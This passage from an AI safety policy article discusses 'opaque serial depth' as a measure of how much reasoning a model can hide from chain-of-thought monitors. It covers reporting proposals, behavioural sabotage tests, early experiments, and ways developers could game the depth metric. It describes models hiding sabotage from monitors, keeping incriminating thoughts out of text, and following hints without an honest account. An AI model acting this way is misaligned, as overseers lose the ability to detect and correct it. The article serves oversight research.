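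### What outsiders can check

Outsiders could not verify Pachocki's "factor of two" when he stated it, because OpenAI has published neither Astra's architecture nor GPT-4's. MBaert adds that Pachocki did not specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer, which could differ enormously if the loops share a cache. People with access to the model can test how well it solves problems without a chain of thought, which addresses part of Greenblatt's second question, but they cannot see whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops.

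Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to verify such claims without publishing designs. AI companies would report the range of opaque serial depths across all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would state each depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same method. An outside evaluator would check the figures without needing to see the architecture, if necessary by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false claims.

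Companies would also share tests of how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, including the evidence it would need before using one. The proposal sets no maximum depth, which seems sensible for such a new measure because regulators don't yet know how much monitorability is lost at any given depth.

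### Rules about architecture or about measured behaviour

Some safety researchers doubt that a commitment should mention architecture at all. The opening post of an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, proposes a test of behaviour instead. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors instead of words.) A company would use a model internally only if the model failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after training that drew out this ability. The monitor could use any interpretability tool that the company uses in practice.

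The argument for this approach is that hidden reasoning matters mainly because it could help a model hide sabotage. A company that believes its tools can read a model's vectors can prove it by passing the test. If it fails, it can improve the monitor or go back to a more readable design. The test also covers causes of poor monitorability unrelated to layers, such as training that teaches a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. A later reply adds that "neuralese" is too vague a term for an enforceable ban.

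The main objection in the discussion is that a company would get the result only after it had spent heavily on training, when many employees wanted to release the model. They would argue over how hard the testers should have tried and whether a small fix was enough, and the decision would tend to favour release. Going back to an older architecture would mean paying for the training again. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already look for, whereas a readable chain of thought can reveal things nobody thought to test.

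Supporters of the behavioural test answer that it is easier to remove a new design once there is clear evidence against it. Critics reply that the evidence may come too late. The first model with a new architecture might be no worse, but hidden reasoning might then improve faster with every generation, and the company might depend on the design by the time the trend was visible. Another participant notes that unbounded serial depth, unlike neuralese in general, has a precise mathematical definition, so a rule could ban it.

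Early experiments give each side some support:

- Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families by placing hints in their prompts. The models often followed simple hints without giving an honest account of it, but hardly followed hints that took computation to use. This fits the idea that models with limited depth need text for complicated reasoning.
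- *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is in words or vectors. The methods it covers replace text with only a few vectors, so the finding may not extend to thousands of steps.
- Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained detectors on each loop of a tiny model whose input leaked information about its reward. They worked perfectly, but so did detectors that saw only the input, so their success revealed nothing about the reasoning inside the loop.

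Fatima's result is a warning for anyone who plans to replace chain-of-thought monitoring with tools that read vectors, because a test can make such tools look better than they are. The result also supports one discussion participant's suggestion to combine the two kinds of commitment. A depth limit can apply before training starts, when the design is still easy to change, and the sabotage test can then catch problems that the limit doesn't cover. The participant would also prefer that companies publish monitorability test results rather than have to reach a passing score, since a pass mark gives companies an incentive to adjust the tests.

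### How a developer could tune serial depth

Like attention's share of computation, opaque serial depth depends on how one counts. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 5,728 when calculated by the program and 4,490 when calculated by hand. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they allow more powerful gates and combine operations wherever possible. A developer could search for the shallowest circuit for its own model but quote a loose bound for other developers' models. Expressing depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, as Redwood Research does, prevents this if the evaluator applies the same shortcuts to both models.

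The meaning of a cutoff also depends on how operations are counted. The analysis of Astra cites a definition by Fabien Roger under which a model relies mainly on text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 operations. Roger counts about 400 operations for one pass of GPT-3, so the cutoff would allow 250 loops. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. Redwood's formula therefore gives it a depth of about 8,100, and the same cutoff would allow 12 loops.

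Operations that take little compute can also distort the measured depth. DeepSeek V4 Pro runs a small iterative normalization twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The calculation involves only 16 numbers at a time and no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call the model's high score a flaw in their definition. Without these operations, the longest remaining chain is 25 per cent shorter. DeepSeek could probably switch to a shallower normalization and report a depth up to a quarter lower, although the model would be no easier to monitor. An evaluator could exclude such operations, but would then have to decide case by case which ones are harmless.

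A developer could also report the depth of a looped model at a low setting and raise the setting after approval. The rule would have to use the greatest depth at which the model works well, including after light fine-tuning. Splitting the work between models is harder to catch, because agents that exchange vectors or parts of their KV caches can share a large amount of hidden reasoning with little increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the total computation such a group can do without passing through readable text.

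Legitimate ways of lowering the depth are less of a problem than they are for attention, because using fewer layers or moving parameters into parallel experts shortens the chain of hidden steps. A cutoff could also be placed in a wide gap, since open models have depths below 17,000 and a small transformer that reasons in vectors for 1,000 steps exceeds two million. One extra layer would therefore rarely change a model's class.

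There is no such room if the limit has to guarantee safety by itself. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity about such limits, and they told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. He considers a bound in the hundreds meaningless. The analysis of Astra assumes that he meant hundreds of layers, not individual operations. If so, a depth cutoff could keep out models that reason almost entirely in vectors, but it would not prove that an ordinary 100-layer transformer is too shallow to plan in secret.
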